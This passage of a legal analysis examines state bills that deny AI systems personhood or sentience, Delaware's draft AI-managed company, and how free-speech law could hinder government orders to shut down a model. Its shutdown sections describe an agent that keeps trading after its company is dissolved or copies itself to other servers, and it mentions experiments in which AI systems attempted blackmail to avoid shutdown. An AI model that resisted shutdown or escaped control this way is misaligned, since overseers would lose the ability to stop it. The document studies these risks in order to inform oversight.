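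If the evidence changed, the declaration would not bind Congress, other states or a later Ohio legislature. It might also carry little weight in a constitutional case. The US Supreme Court said in 2007 that it had a duty to review Congress's factual findings for itself when constitutional rights were at stake, so a federal judge deciding whether an AI system held such a right could disregard Ohio's declaration. Until one of these bodies acted, though, Ohio officials would have to apply a statement they might know to be untrue.

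If the declaration turned out to be wrong, people could still improve their treatment of a suspended model, but not of a deleted one. The bill does not distinguish between suspension and deletion. A legislature worried about safety could let owners suspend any system immediately and still ask them to keep the weights of the few systems about which experts seriously disagree.

### The bills in other states

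HB 469 followed a similar Missouri bill, House Bill 1462, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", which the state's House of Representatives received earlier in 2025. Much of the wording is almost the same, but the bills treat parent companies differently, which matters to victims. Missouri's bill lets a court hold parent companies accountable in three situations. Ohio's lists the same situations as exceptions to a rule that parent companies are not liable. The Missouri sponsor's replacement for the next session, *HB 1746*, again declared AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law.

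Washington, South Carolina and Missouri considered bills that copied the definitions in Utah's statute and its list of eleven kinds of non-person, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a Regulatory Review essay by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem. The Washington bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights, and it listed AI as a non-person alongside weather and astronomical objects.

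| State | Bill | Main content | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | HB 1462 (2025) and HB 1746 (2026) | Nonsentience, no personhood, human liability | Not enacted |
| Ohio | HB 469 (2025) | Nonsentience, no personhood, human liability | In a House committee |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 (2026) | No consciousness or sentience, no marriage or other rights | Not enacted |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 (2026) | No personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March, not enacted |
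| Washington | Rep. Hunter Abell's bill (2025) | No personhood for AI, nature and other non-humans | Not enacted |
| South Carolina | A bill based on Utah's | No personhood for AI, nature and other non-humans | Not enacted |
| Kentucky | Rep. Adrielle Camuel's proposal (September 2026) | No personhood, no escape from criminal liability | Awaiting the 2027 session |

Still only four states had enacted such a law by 1 September 2026, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026). By then, the legislatures of Missouri, Wisconsin, Oklahoma, Washington and South Carolina had finished their regular sessions, so supporters there will need new bills in 2027. The bill's failure in Oklahoma is the most surprising, given the House vote.

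The Kentucky proposal comes from a Democrat, Camuel, so the idea is not confined to Republicans. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a plan to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability. Camuel is concerned about people who use AI to commit crimes, according to *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026).

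*Denying Personhood to AI*, which Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander published in May 2026, is the fullest study of these bills. They compared the bills' texts, examined the sponsors' motives and counted bills in twelve states since 2022. Many share nearly identical passages, and the researchers found ample evidence that supporters had coordinated across state lines. They also found that the bills' focus moved from nature to AI in 2025, and that sponsors have since spoken more about religion, liability and the safety of children who use chatbots. The researchers especially doubt the child-safety reason, because a child can become attached to a chatbot whatever its legal status.

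They also found almost no organised opposition and little input from experts on AI or consciousness. Ohio is a partial exception, since TechNet opposed HB 469 and Scott suggested detailed changes, though TechNet's objections were to the definition and the liability rules. The shared wording helps explain why states with different problems have produced the same list of prohibitions. It does not show that the bills are bad, because American legislators often copy one another's laws.

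### Are such laws premature?

Alexander and Caviola do not want today's language models to have legal personhood, but they object to ruling it out for every future system because some limited legal status might make advanced agents easier to hold to account. They acknowledge that an AI system with property and contracts could accumulate dangerous power, and that a company could create huge numbers of digital voters. They prefer to address these dangers with narrow laws, such as a ban on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts. They think legislatures should not rule on consciousness while scientists disagree about it.

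Rost's main criticism is that the laws make no provision for revision. None expires after a set period, provides for scientific review or distinguishes present systems from later ones. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Rost also fears that a declaration would discourage research, as happened after Congress barred a federal health agency from promoting gun control in 1996. That law did not prohibit research on gun violence, but funding for such research fell by 96 per cent. The comparison is loose, as Rost partly concedes, because HB 469 does not change anyone's research budget.

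The criticism of legislating on consciousness applies to fewer laws than Rost implies. According to the essay, at least nine states have introduced or enacted laws that deny AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status, but the four laws in force concern personhood and contain no claim about consciousness.

Supporters reply that waiting has risks too. Ehrett, a lawyer who wrote a policy brief for the Institute for Family Studies, argues that because law develops by analogy, judges could gradually extend the rights of companies to AI systems. In an excerpt from the brief, *New IFS policy brief explores the debate over AI and personhood*, he presents HB 469 as an attempt to rebut such arguments before they succeed. In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) reject the analogy between companies and AI, arguing that a company's personhood depends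 on the accountable human beings behind it.

These are good reasons for a legislature to settle the question of personhood now. They do not support the declaration of nonsentience, because a judge can reject the analogy with companies without knowing whether an AI system feels anything. Of the supporters' arguments, only Claggett's religious one bears on the declaration. If moral standing comes from bearing the image of God, no experiment could show that a machine has it, and a review clause would be pointless. Many Ohioans may share that belief, but it concerns how much a machine's feelings would matter morally, while the bill denies that the feelings could exist.

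*Digital minds governance*, a report based on interviews with experts, found that all 27 interviewees who discussed the bills had concerns about them. Many also thought the bills were unlikely to have much effect.

Rost proposes two remedies that would leave the ban on personhood in place for now. The law could expire after ten years unless the legislature renewed it, or a major scientific assessment could trigger a compulsory review. The United Kingdom has a standing committee that advises on animal sentience as the science develops. A legislature can repeal a law that lacks these provisions, but someone must first persuade a busy majority to take it up, and Claggett's difficulty in getting a vote shows how hard that is. An expiry date would do owners little harm, because AI systems would still be property if the ban lapsed.

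## Delaware's proposed AI company and the power to dissolve corporations

Officials in Delaware want to create a kind of company that must have an AI system as its manager, which Ohio's bill would prohibit. Delaware's choice matters well beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

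The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Delaware News reported that the state's AI Commission would draft the legislation by January. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill, and Quinn's article still linked to the June text. Spotlight Delaware expects the bill to reach the legislature in 2027, where it would need the votes of three-fifths of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

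### A company whose manager is a program

An AIC has a single owner, called the member, who puts in cash and designates an AI agent as manager to run the business. The company can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued, and it may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. AICs would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials exempt selected businesses from some of the usual rules. The draft lets an AIC test its services only with other organisations, because the definition of a "counterparty" excludes individuals. Members of the public therefore could not be an AIC's customers during the trial, although it could still harm them.

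The company would hold these rights, and the agent would hold almost none. The draft calls the agent a "person" wherever that word refers to the manager, whereas North Dakota and Tennessee exclude AI from their definitions. But this mostly gives the agent burdens. The law would presume that it knows whatever it can derive from its training and that it intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. The operating agreement, which contains the company's internal rules, would bind the agent, but the draft names only the AIC and the member as able to enforce it. Duties like these might be enough to make the agent a legal person on the Orthodox View, but they are far too few on Kurki's Bundle Theory.

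Under Delaware's draft, the AI agent manages the company, but people still own the agent. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, considers the bolder step of making a self-aware AI system a legal person, so that it can serve as a director or manager in its own right instead of being the firm's property.

The member therefore keeps the owner's usual powers. It may change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", but must amend the operating agreement if the agreement's summary of the agent becomes incorrect. The agent must document every action, and the member and state officials may read the records. The member must keep these records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for two years after the trial. This duty would bar the member from erasing the logs, but probably not from erasing the weights.

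The draft's sponsors have described a broader role for agents in lawsuits than its June text allows. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that agents might file and defend lawsuits. But under the June text, "only the member" may bring a case in the company's name to enforce its rights, so an agent facing deletion could not ask for an injunction unless the member agreed. If the legislature rewrote this clause to match the sponsors' public statements, the agent could use the company's standing against its own owner.

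### What the draft requires before and during a shutdown

Every applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its agent when the trial ends, or sooner if officials suspend or revoke its participation. This is much closer to a shutdown rule than anything in Ohio's bill. But the draft does not define "terminate", so an applicant that could only suspend its agent would probably meet the requirement. The applicant also swears only that it can terminate the agent, and no clause plainly orders it to do so.

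Applicants must also submit a plan for winding down the test when the trial ends, if they leave early, or if officials remove them. For a removal, the plan must describe emergency measures to "promptly cease any unauthorized activity by the AI agent" and explain who will take over the company's obligations to its customers. The committee that admits applicants must decide whether they can monitor and terminate what they are testing. The committee could ask for a demonstration and would be wise to do so, since an agent that stops on request in a controlled test may be harder to stop when it is running on several providers' servers.

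The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, administers the sandbox. The administrator can suspend or revoke a company's participation immediately and order the AIC dissolved. This requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the company has done, is doing or is about to do something the draft forbids, including anything "contrary to public policy or harmful to the interests of this State". The draft goes further than Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's description, which mentions only that officials could ask a court to dissolve an AIC.

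These grounds have a gap, because they refer to the conduct of the participant, meaning the member. If the agent broke the law without the member's knowledge, the member could argue that it had done nothing and that the AIC, a separate entity, had acted. The committee could close the gap by rule, since the draft lets it add grounds.

A member can appeal the administrator's decision to the committee. The Secretary of State chairs the committee, and its ten voting members include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court. The committee's decision is final, and the draft rules out judicial review under the state's administrative procedure law and any other appeal. But a state statute cannot remove claims under the federal Constitution, so a member could still argue in court that Delaware had ended the company without due process. If that case went through the state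 courts, the Chief Justice might have to stand aside.

Each test must finish within 24 months of registration, and the sandbox closes after 30 months. The act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless the legislature extends it. But the end of a test does not dissolve the company, and the draft has no clause about AICs that still exist when the act expires. Some claims against a dissolved AIC can arrive up to three years after it publishes a notice, which could be long after the act expires. A sentence keeping the winding-up rules in force for existing AICs would solve this problem.

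### How the law ends a company

The AIC's ending provisions adapt methods that already apply to other companies.

| Way of ending | Ordinary Delaware corporation | AIC under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary dissolution | The directors propose it and a majority of the voting shares approves | The member decides alone |
| Unpaid taxes | The charter becomes void after one year | The state cancels the company after three years |
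| Court order | The Attorney General asks the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter for abuse of corporate powers | A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General asks the Court of Chancery to dissolve it for cause |
| Official's order | No general power to end a company for misconduct | The sandbox administrator can order dissolution at once |
| Loss of the owner | The shares pass to somebody else | Automatic dissolution |

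Dissolution begins the winding up, during which the company still exists, but only to collect its assets, pay its debts, settle its disputes and give whatever is left to its owners. An AIC would then file a certificate of cancellation, which ends its existence.

Dissolving a company is likely to take a state much longer if the company has not joined a trial like Delaware's. In August 2020 Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights organisation chartered in that state, alleging that its leaders had spent its money on themselves and their associates. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021 and announced that it would reincorporate there, but a federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy that May because the NRA had not filed it in good faith.

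In March 2022, after written arguments and a hearing, Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the claims for dissolution. He thought that the allegations were serious but that they did not describe the kind of public harm that would justify a "corporate death penalty", and he was concerned about the speech and assembly rights of the NRA's millions of members. The rest of the case went to trial, and in February 2024 a jury found the former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, liable for misusing the organisation's money and ordered him to repay millions of dollars.

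The NRA had nineteen months to fight the dissolution claims and kept operating throughout. An AIC would get an immediate order and an appeal to a committee. The difference is defensible, because an AIC's owner would have joined a temporary trial on those terms and could have used an ordinary company instead. A second reason is that Cohen was concerned for the human beings who had joined the NRA, whereas an AIC would have a single member with mainly a financial interest at stake.

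### Revoking an AIC while its agent is running

Taking away an AI system's company status does not stop the computer it runs on, although writers who favour granting that status can correctly point out that the state may always revoke it.

Suppose an AIC buys spare space on cargo ships and resells it. It has $400,000 in cash and owes shipping lines $550,000. Its agent runs on rented servers, using weights that the member trained and transferred to the company. The AIC values those weights at $500,000 on its books, so it meets the capital rules. In the tenth month, the administrator learns that the member has allowed the agent to speculate in oil, which is outside the company's stated purpose. The administrator revokes the member's participation and orders the AIC dissolved.

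The agent is still placing orders a minute later. The AIC still exists to wind up its affairs, and the draft even lets it keep trading for a reasonable time after dissolution if that gets a better price for its assets. To stop the agent, either the member has to use the shutdown ability it swore it had, or the server company has to cut the agent off. If the member refuses, the state can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver, who would take control of the server account and suspend the agent.

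The receiver has good reason not to delete the agent. The company owes $150,000 more than it has in cash, and its only other asset is the agent's weights, so the creditors would object if anyone destroyed them. The receiver sells the weights to a trading firm in Texas for $200,000 and pays the shipping lines in full. Ignoring costs, the member receives the remaining $50,000. The AIC then files its certificate of cancellation, but the agent is still running a week later, speculating in oil for the Texas firm.

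Nothing in the draft forbids the sale. If the member had kept the weights and only lent them to the AIC, the member could have taken them back. If the agent had copied itself to another server before the revocation, cancelling the AIC would not affect the copy, which would be running without any company. Similarly, after New York's highest court took away the charter of the North River Sugar Refining Company in 1890 for joining the Sugar Trust, the trust reorganised as a New Jersey company and went on refining sugar.

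Conversely, deleting the agent would not have dissolved the company. If the member had only wiped the weights, the AIC would still have had its cash and debts. The member would have had to run the business itself and designate a new agent within 30 days. After 30 days without an agent, a creditor or an official could have asked the court to dissolve the company.

A regulator that wants to stop a dangerous system therefore needs power over the software as well as the company. Delaware could provide this power by requiring a participant to suspend its agent on revocation and by forbidding anyone to sell or restart the weights without the administrator's consent. Creditors might then recover less, which is a reason to require more capital at the start.

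### Could the company call deletion a taking?

If Delaware ordered an AIC to delete its agent, the company might object that the state was taking its property. The Constitution requires governments to pay for property they take, including property taken from companies. This rule binds only governments, so it would not help an AIC against its own member.

The company would first have to own the agent. Many businesses rent their models from a developer, and an AIC that did so would have a contract but would not own the weights. The draft also refers to the agent as the applicant's, without specifying who owns it once the AIC exists. In either case, the member would have to bring the claim, since the agent cannot.

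Even an AIC that owned its weights probably could not prevent their deletion through a takings claim, because the usual remedy for a taking is money. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the US Supreme Court said that courts have no need to block a taking as long as the owner can obtain compensation afterwards.

The state might not have to pay. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying for the trees. A model that was breaking into other people's computers would be an easier case for the state. A harmless model whose trial had ended would be harder, but in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court held that a company that gave trade secrets to a regulator, knowing how the government might use them, had no claim to compensation when the government used them that way. Similarly,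 an AIC's owner would have agreed to a temporary trial in return for a liability shield and sworn that it could terminate the agent.

The Court limited that reasoning in 2015, when it refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit for which farmers had to give up part of their crop. Delaware would have a weak case if it demanded the deletion of a model the owner also used in its ordinary business. An order to suspend the model, or to stop using it in the AIC, would be easier to defend and would usually be enough.

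### Companies without owners

Delaware's draft partly responds to an older idea for putting software in control of a company. Starting in 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing American law might already allow this. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, gives it money and software, and writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the software decides. The person then resigns, leaving the LLC with no members. Under a uniform law that some states have adopted, an LLC with no members dissolves after 90 days, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Another version uses two companies that own each other.

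If this worked, the software would control a company, as in Halsey's example from Idaho, but there would be no owner to order a shutdown. Dissolution would also be harder, because the uniform law relies mostly on members to ask a court for it. The state could still dissolve the company for failing to file reports or pay fees, but a competent program would presumably file and pay on time.

Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that judges would accept a company that nobody owns, because legislatures wrote these laws for businesses with members. No court is known to have approved one. Nay argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company without a human in charge. But Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC in Delaware because of the "human touches"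 in the state's rules, according to Government Technology.

The AIC draft closes the simplest version of this loophole. An AIC dissolves automatically if it has no member, its operating agreement cannot give it more than one member, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. But the draft lets a Delaware LLC be the member and does not expressly forbid the AIC from owning that LLC, so it seems the two could own each other. The committee could refuse such an application, but a clear prohibition would be better, especially if the legislature later allows AICs outside the sandbox.

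In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems run but which must have identifiable human owners. The proposal responds to the difficulty of telling which AI did what. In the paper's opening story, an AI agent working through an app on someone's phone makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models about a slow internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some agent in the chain had connected the house to a defence contractor's network.

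An A-corp would own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits. Each of its acts would need a secure digital certificate, which the human owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then grant other AIs limited permission to use it. The law would not treat an act without the certificate as the A-corp's. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs that control an A-corp's resources to share them only with AIs that have the same goals. Each A-corp would then become a stable unit that courts could fine or reward.

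Cancelling the certificate would cut an agent off more quickly than dissolution would, since banks and customers could see at once that its orders had no legal effect. Cancellation would not stop the agent from doing things that need nobody's agreement, such as breaking into a network. The scheme might also make a shutdown harder, because it relies on AIs wanting to keep resources for their goals, and an agent with resources to lose has more reason to resist dissolution. Arbel and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

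### The dispute over the liability shield

Most criticism of Delaware's plan has been about who pays for an AIC's mistakes. The member would not ordinarily owe the company's debts. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers this protection too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asked why anyone would want an entity "designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability", referring to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objected that the plan's public advocates are the official who would run it and the founder whose firm is helping to build it.

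James Comer, the Republican chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot reports that he warned of possible federal legislation. The news release, carried by Targeted News Service, also complains of a lack of transparency. Under the draft, the state's freedom of information law would not cover records that participants submit, which supports that complaint.

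Zeberkiewicz replied to Spotlight Delaware that the shield is "like any limited liability company". Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the proposal, said that agents already carry out transactions for which no party is clearly accountable. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that a legal identity gives victims a definite party to sue, and that banning such companies would drive them offshore. The state also has a financial interest, since taxes and fees from companies supply about a third of its revenue and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year.

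Callahan exaggerates the gap in accountability. Chesterman notes that the law can already bind a company that uses trading programs. But Zeberkiewicz has a point, because a business can already put a risky activity into an ordinary LLC with very little money in it. An AIC's owner would have to keep the company adequately capitalised or lose its liability shield. The owner would also be liable for using the AIC for a "willful" violation of law, which the draft defines to include conduct the owner should have known was prohibited. And the draft leaves room for a victim to sue the owner for its own carelessness, for instance in training the agent.

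According to Jenkins, the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the shield would work. The draft gives some reason for doubt, because it requires the member to add money whenever the company would otherwise be undercapitalised, counts contingent liabilities in that test, and lets creditors enforce the duty. Read literally, the draft would require the member of an AIC that caused $20 million of damage to add enough money to cover it, which would make the shield worth very little. But another clause provides that the member does not owe the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so the drafters need to decide between the two.

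Their choice would affect how readily owners shut agents down. A member that can lose only its initial capital may let a profitable but erratic agent keep running, because the company's creditors and victims would bear any larger loss. If the member had to cover the damage, it would have a strong reason to suspend the agent at the first sign of trouble. The Secretary of State could create part of this incentive by setting a high minimum capital, since the draft doesn't specify the amount.

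### An AIC visits Idaho

Suppose an AIC rents servers from a hosting company in Boise. After a fee dispute, the host deletes the AIC's weights, and the AIC sues for the loss of its property. The host replies that Idaho does not grant personhood to artificial intelligence.

The reply should fail, because the plaintiff is a company and the AI agent is only its manager. States routinely let companies from other states register and do business, and they normally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs and its owners' liability. The host's best argument would be that Delaware's statute calls the agent a "person". A judge could answer that this definition concerns only the company's management.

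The liability shield is less certain to hold in other states. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez compare the AIC with the series LLC, a Delaware invention that divides one company into compartments with separate debts. Lawyers warn that states without series LLCs may not respect the compartments. An Idaho judge who thought the AIC contrary to local policy might similarly let a local creditor sue the member directly. The draft partly addresses this problem by letting the committee make agreements with regulators elsewhere, but these could not override an Idaho statute. The exemptions Delaware gives a participant from its own rules would have no effect in Idaho.

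Idaho's legislature could also refuse to register AICs, since states may set conditions for out-of-state companies. The federal Constitution, however, limits their power to obstruct interstate trade. Ohio's pending bill would treat the agent's appointment as void, which might leave an AIC from another state without a manager recognised in Ohio. None of these rules would stop the member in Delaware from suspending the agent. The weights would already be lost by the time of the dispute with the host, and the rules would determine only whether the company could recover their value.

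## Free speech as an obstacle to shutting down a model: Garcia v. Character Technologies and after

A government that orders a company to stop running an AI model may have to defend the order under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The developer could argue that the order silences the company, and users could argue that it cuts them off from information and ideas. Neither argument requires the model to be a legal person. American courts have barely begun to consider these arguments, and the best-known ruling so far is in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

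### The Character.AI lawsuit

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app and fell in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the chatbot. Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing power and later licensed its model.

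The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because Character.AI's users had a right to receive what the chatbots produced. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

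Conway first accepted that the company could assert its users' rights even though the users were not parties to the case. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court allowed in 1976 to challenge a law that barred beer sales to young men but not to young women. By the same reasoning, a developer facing a government shutdown order could argue on behalf of millions of users without any of them joining the lawsuit.

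But the company also had to show that what its users would lose was speech. It pointed out that the First Amendment protects video games and social media. Conway answered that the defendants had to explain how a chatbot resembles those media, and had not. She wrote that they had failed to articulate "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were speech "at this stage".

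In a footnote, Conway added that a chatbot is not a "person" and so the Bill of Rights does not protect it, citing a 1983 ruling about a talking cat.

The law professor Eric Goldman criticised the order in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on his blog. He called the footnote a straw man, since nobody had claimed any rights for the chatbot. He also thought that words strung together are obviously speech, and that the real difficulty is deciding whose speech they are. The defendants had avoided that difficulty by talking only about listeners, but this left the judge with speech that apparently had no speaker. Goldman suspects they avoided it because a company that calls itself the publisher of a chatbot's words may be held liable for them in other cases, such as a defamation suit.

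The order left most of the constitutional questions open. Conway did not rule out deciding later that the output was speech, and she did not consider whether the company had speech rights of its own or how strong a reason the state would need to restrict the app. She let the product liability claims continue only where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas its chatbots expressed, though Goldman doubts that anyone can separate the two.

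*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case page by the free-speech organisation FIRE, explains that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had ruled on the speech question. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

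### The model, the developer and the user

A model that claimed free speech for itself would need both constitutional rights and a way to get into court. Some scholars argue that existing law does not exclude such rights for a sufficiently complex system, but no court has recognised them, and Conway's footnote weighs against them.

The developer's claim is much more conventional. Companies have speech rights, which the Supreme Court has explained as protecting the rights of the human beings who make them up. Users have rights as listeners, and also as speakers when they use a model to help them write. These claims belong to people and companies, so the nonpersonhood statutes in Idaho, Utah and elsewhere do not affect them.

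The company's and its users' free speech claims would hinder different government acts. Both the company and its users could object if a state ordered the company to suspend or delete a model. The company would probably have its strongest objection to an order to retrain the model to give different answers, since officials would be dictating what it publishes. Users would have a stronger objection than the company if officials monitored the model by reading its conversations, because people ask fewer questions when the state reads what they write.

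These free speech arguments do not stop an owner from switching off its own model. The First Amendment restricts governments, so users who missed GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 had no constitutional claim against the company. The developer's free speech claim could even strengthen the owner's power to shut a model down. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. If running a chatbot is a form of publishing, a law that required a company to keep one available might be unconstitutional for the same reason. A law that only required the company to store the weights would be less vulnerable to this challenge, because the company would not have to publish anything.

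Officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by getting a private company to suppress speech for them. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association, which New York had tried to dissolve, sue a state regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it because of its support for gun rights. A regulator who threatened a cloud provider to get a model taken offline because of unwelcome opinions in its output could expect a similar lawsuit.

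### The argument that AI output deserves protection

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue for First Amendment protection of AI output without claiming that a model has anything to express. They first argue that a company that chooses training data and corrects a model's answers is trying to produce reliable answers, much as a newspaper owner hires reporters to produce reliable news. They concede that this comparison may imply too much protection, because companies influence their speech in many ways, including hiring and firing, and the First Amendment surely does not protect all of them. A model also produces many sentences that nobody at the company foresaw.

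Volokh and colleagues put more weight on the listener's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign governments that sent it may have had no First Amendment rights, but the Americans who received it did. Readers likewise have a protected interest in reading Aristotle and Machiavelli, even though dead authors have no rights. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state that forbids AI output that criticizes the government or discusses abortion or climate change. Such a law would deprive voters of arguments they might find persuasive, whether or not the program that wrote those arguments has rights.

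The last argument treats a model as a tool, like a camera. Several appeals courts have held that people have a right to film the police in public, because the recording helps them speak about what they saw. Someone who drafts a pamphlet with a chatbot is also using technology to help them speak.

Developers can also cite rulings that computer code is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal judge and then an appeal panel ruled that his source code, the version programmers read, was protected expression. The full appeal court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but never decided it. Two other appeal courts took a similar view of code in 2000 and 2001, but they also held that the government may regulate what code does. The 2001 decision, *Universal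 City Studios v. Corley*, upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

These cases support First Amendment protection for source code more strongly than for model weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not the weights, which nobody reads number by number. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program meant for machines. The appeal court in Bernstein's case left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, although Mark and Scher say the court declined to protect it. Their comparison is still a good one, and it suggests that an order to delete weights would raise a speech problem mainly by ending the model's output.

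*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the most recent Supreme Court decision that both sides use. Florida and Texas had restricted how social media companies remove and rank posts. The majority said that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and it sent the cases back to the lower courts. A developer can argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests and to answer others in a certain tone. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide what is hateful. Conway relied on that opinion in *Garcia*. Goldman correctly objected that it is not the law, but the majority did not answer Barrett's question.

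### The argument that it is nobody's protected speech

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that when a chatbot produces a sentence, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. A video game designer writes code to tell a particular story, whereas a chatbot's developer wants a system that can produce almost any idea, including ideas the developer has never considered or would reject. The developer also cannot control the output precisely, because nobody writes the weights by hand and nobody can read them well enough to predict the next answer. Salib compares developers to parents, whose children's remarks are not the parents' speech.

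On this view, the user is not the speaker either, because people consult a chatbot to get something they have not already thought of. The model might be a speaker in the ordinary sense, but the Constitution protects only the speech of humans who are in the United States or are its citizens. A company's speech rights come from its human members, so it cannot turn unprotected output into protected speech by owning the machine that produced it.

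Salib thinks the government's power to restrict AI output still has limits, because users have an interest in listening even when the speaker has no protection. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa. The Supreme Court ruled for the government because it had given a legitimate reason. Two years later, in *Pell v. Procunier*, the Court let California refuse journalists interviews with particular prisoners. Salib uses these cases to derive a fairly lenient test for protecting listeners, under which the government needs a genuine and legitimate reason to restrict AI output, but not an overwhelming one.

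Another law professor, Cass Sunstein, thinks the outcome in *Mandel* depended on its being an immigration case, where courts give the government unusual freedom. Salib cites *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) in reply, where the Court gave strong protection to a foreign union organiser already living in the United States. This is a good reply, but *Lamont* remains a problem for Salib's theory. Salib reads it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. The Court did object to the burden of having to request the mail, but it based its ruling on the recipients' right to receive it, and it did not review the law leniently.

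Others reach Salib's conclusion for a different reason. Columbia Journalism Review describes a theory of "speech certainty", under which words are speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. Because machine learning systems lack this certainty, their output would be unprotected. The theory is simple but very broad, since it could also apply to many of the systems that rank news and social media posts, which are trained in similar ways.

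*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) objects that denying protection would "excise human agency" from a new form of communication. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that courts should look at the evidence in each case, including how much of the training data came from humans, whether the user's prompts shape the results, and whether the system acts without human instruction. Mwafulirwa thinks the link between humans and the output is unbroken in current chatbots. Under this approach, an agent that has been working unprompted for weeks would have less protection than a chatbot answering a student's question. That would suit a government worried about safety, because it is more likely to need to stop the unsupervised agent.

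Salib is more persuasive about developers' rights, at least for answers that nobody at the company planned. The case for listeners' rights is stronger, and the Supreme Court has never limited those rights to speech by human authors. A cautious legislature should therefore expect judges to apply the First Amendment to a shutdown order, as Mark and Scher also advise. The main question would then be why the government gave the order.

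### How the reason for a shutdown changes the test

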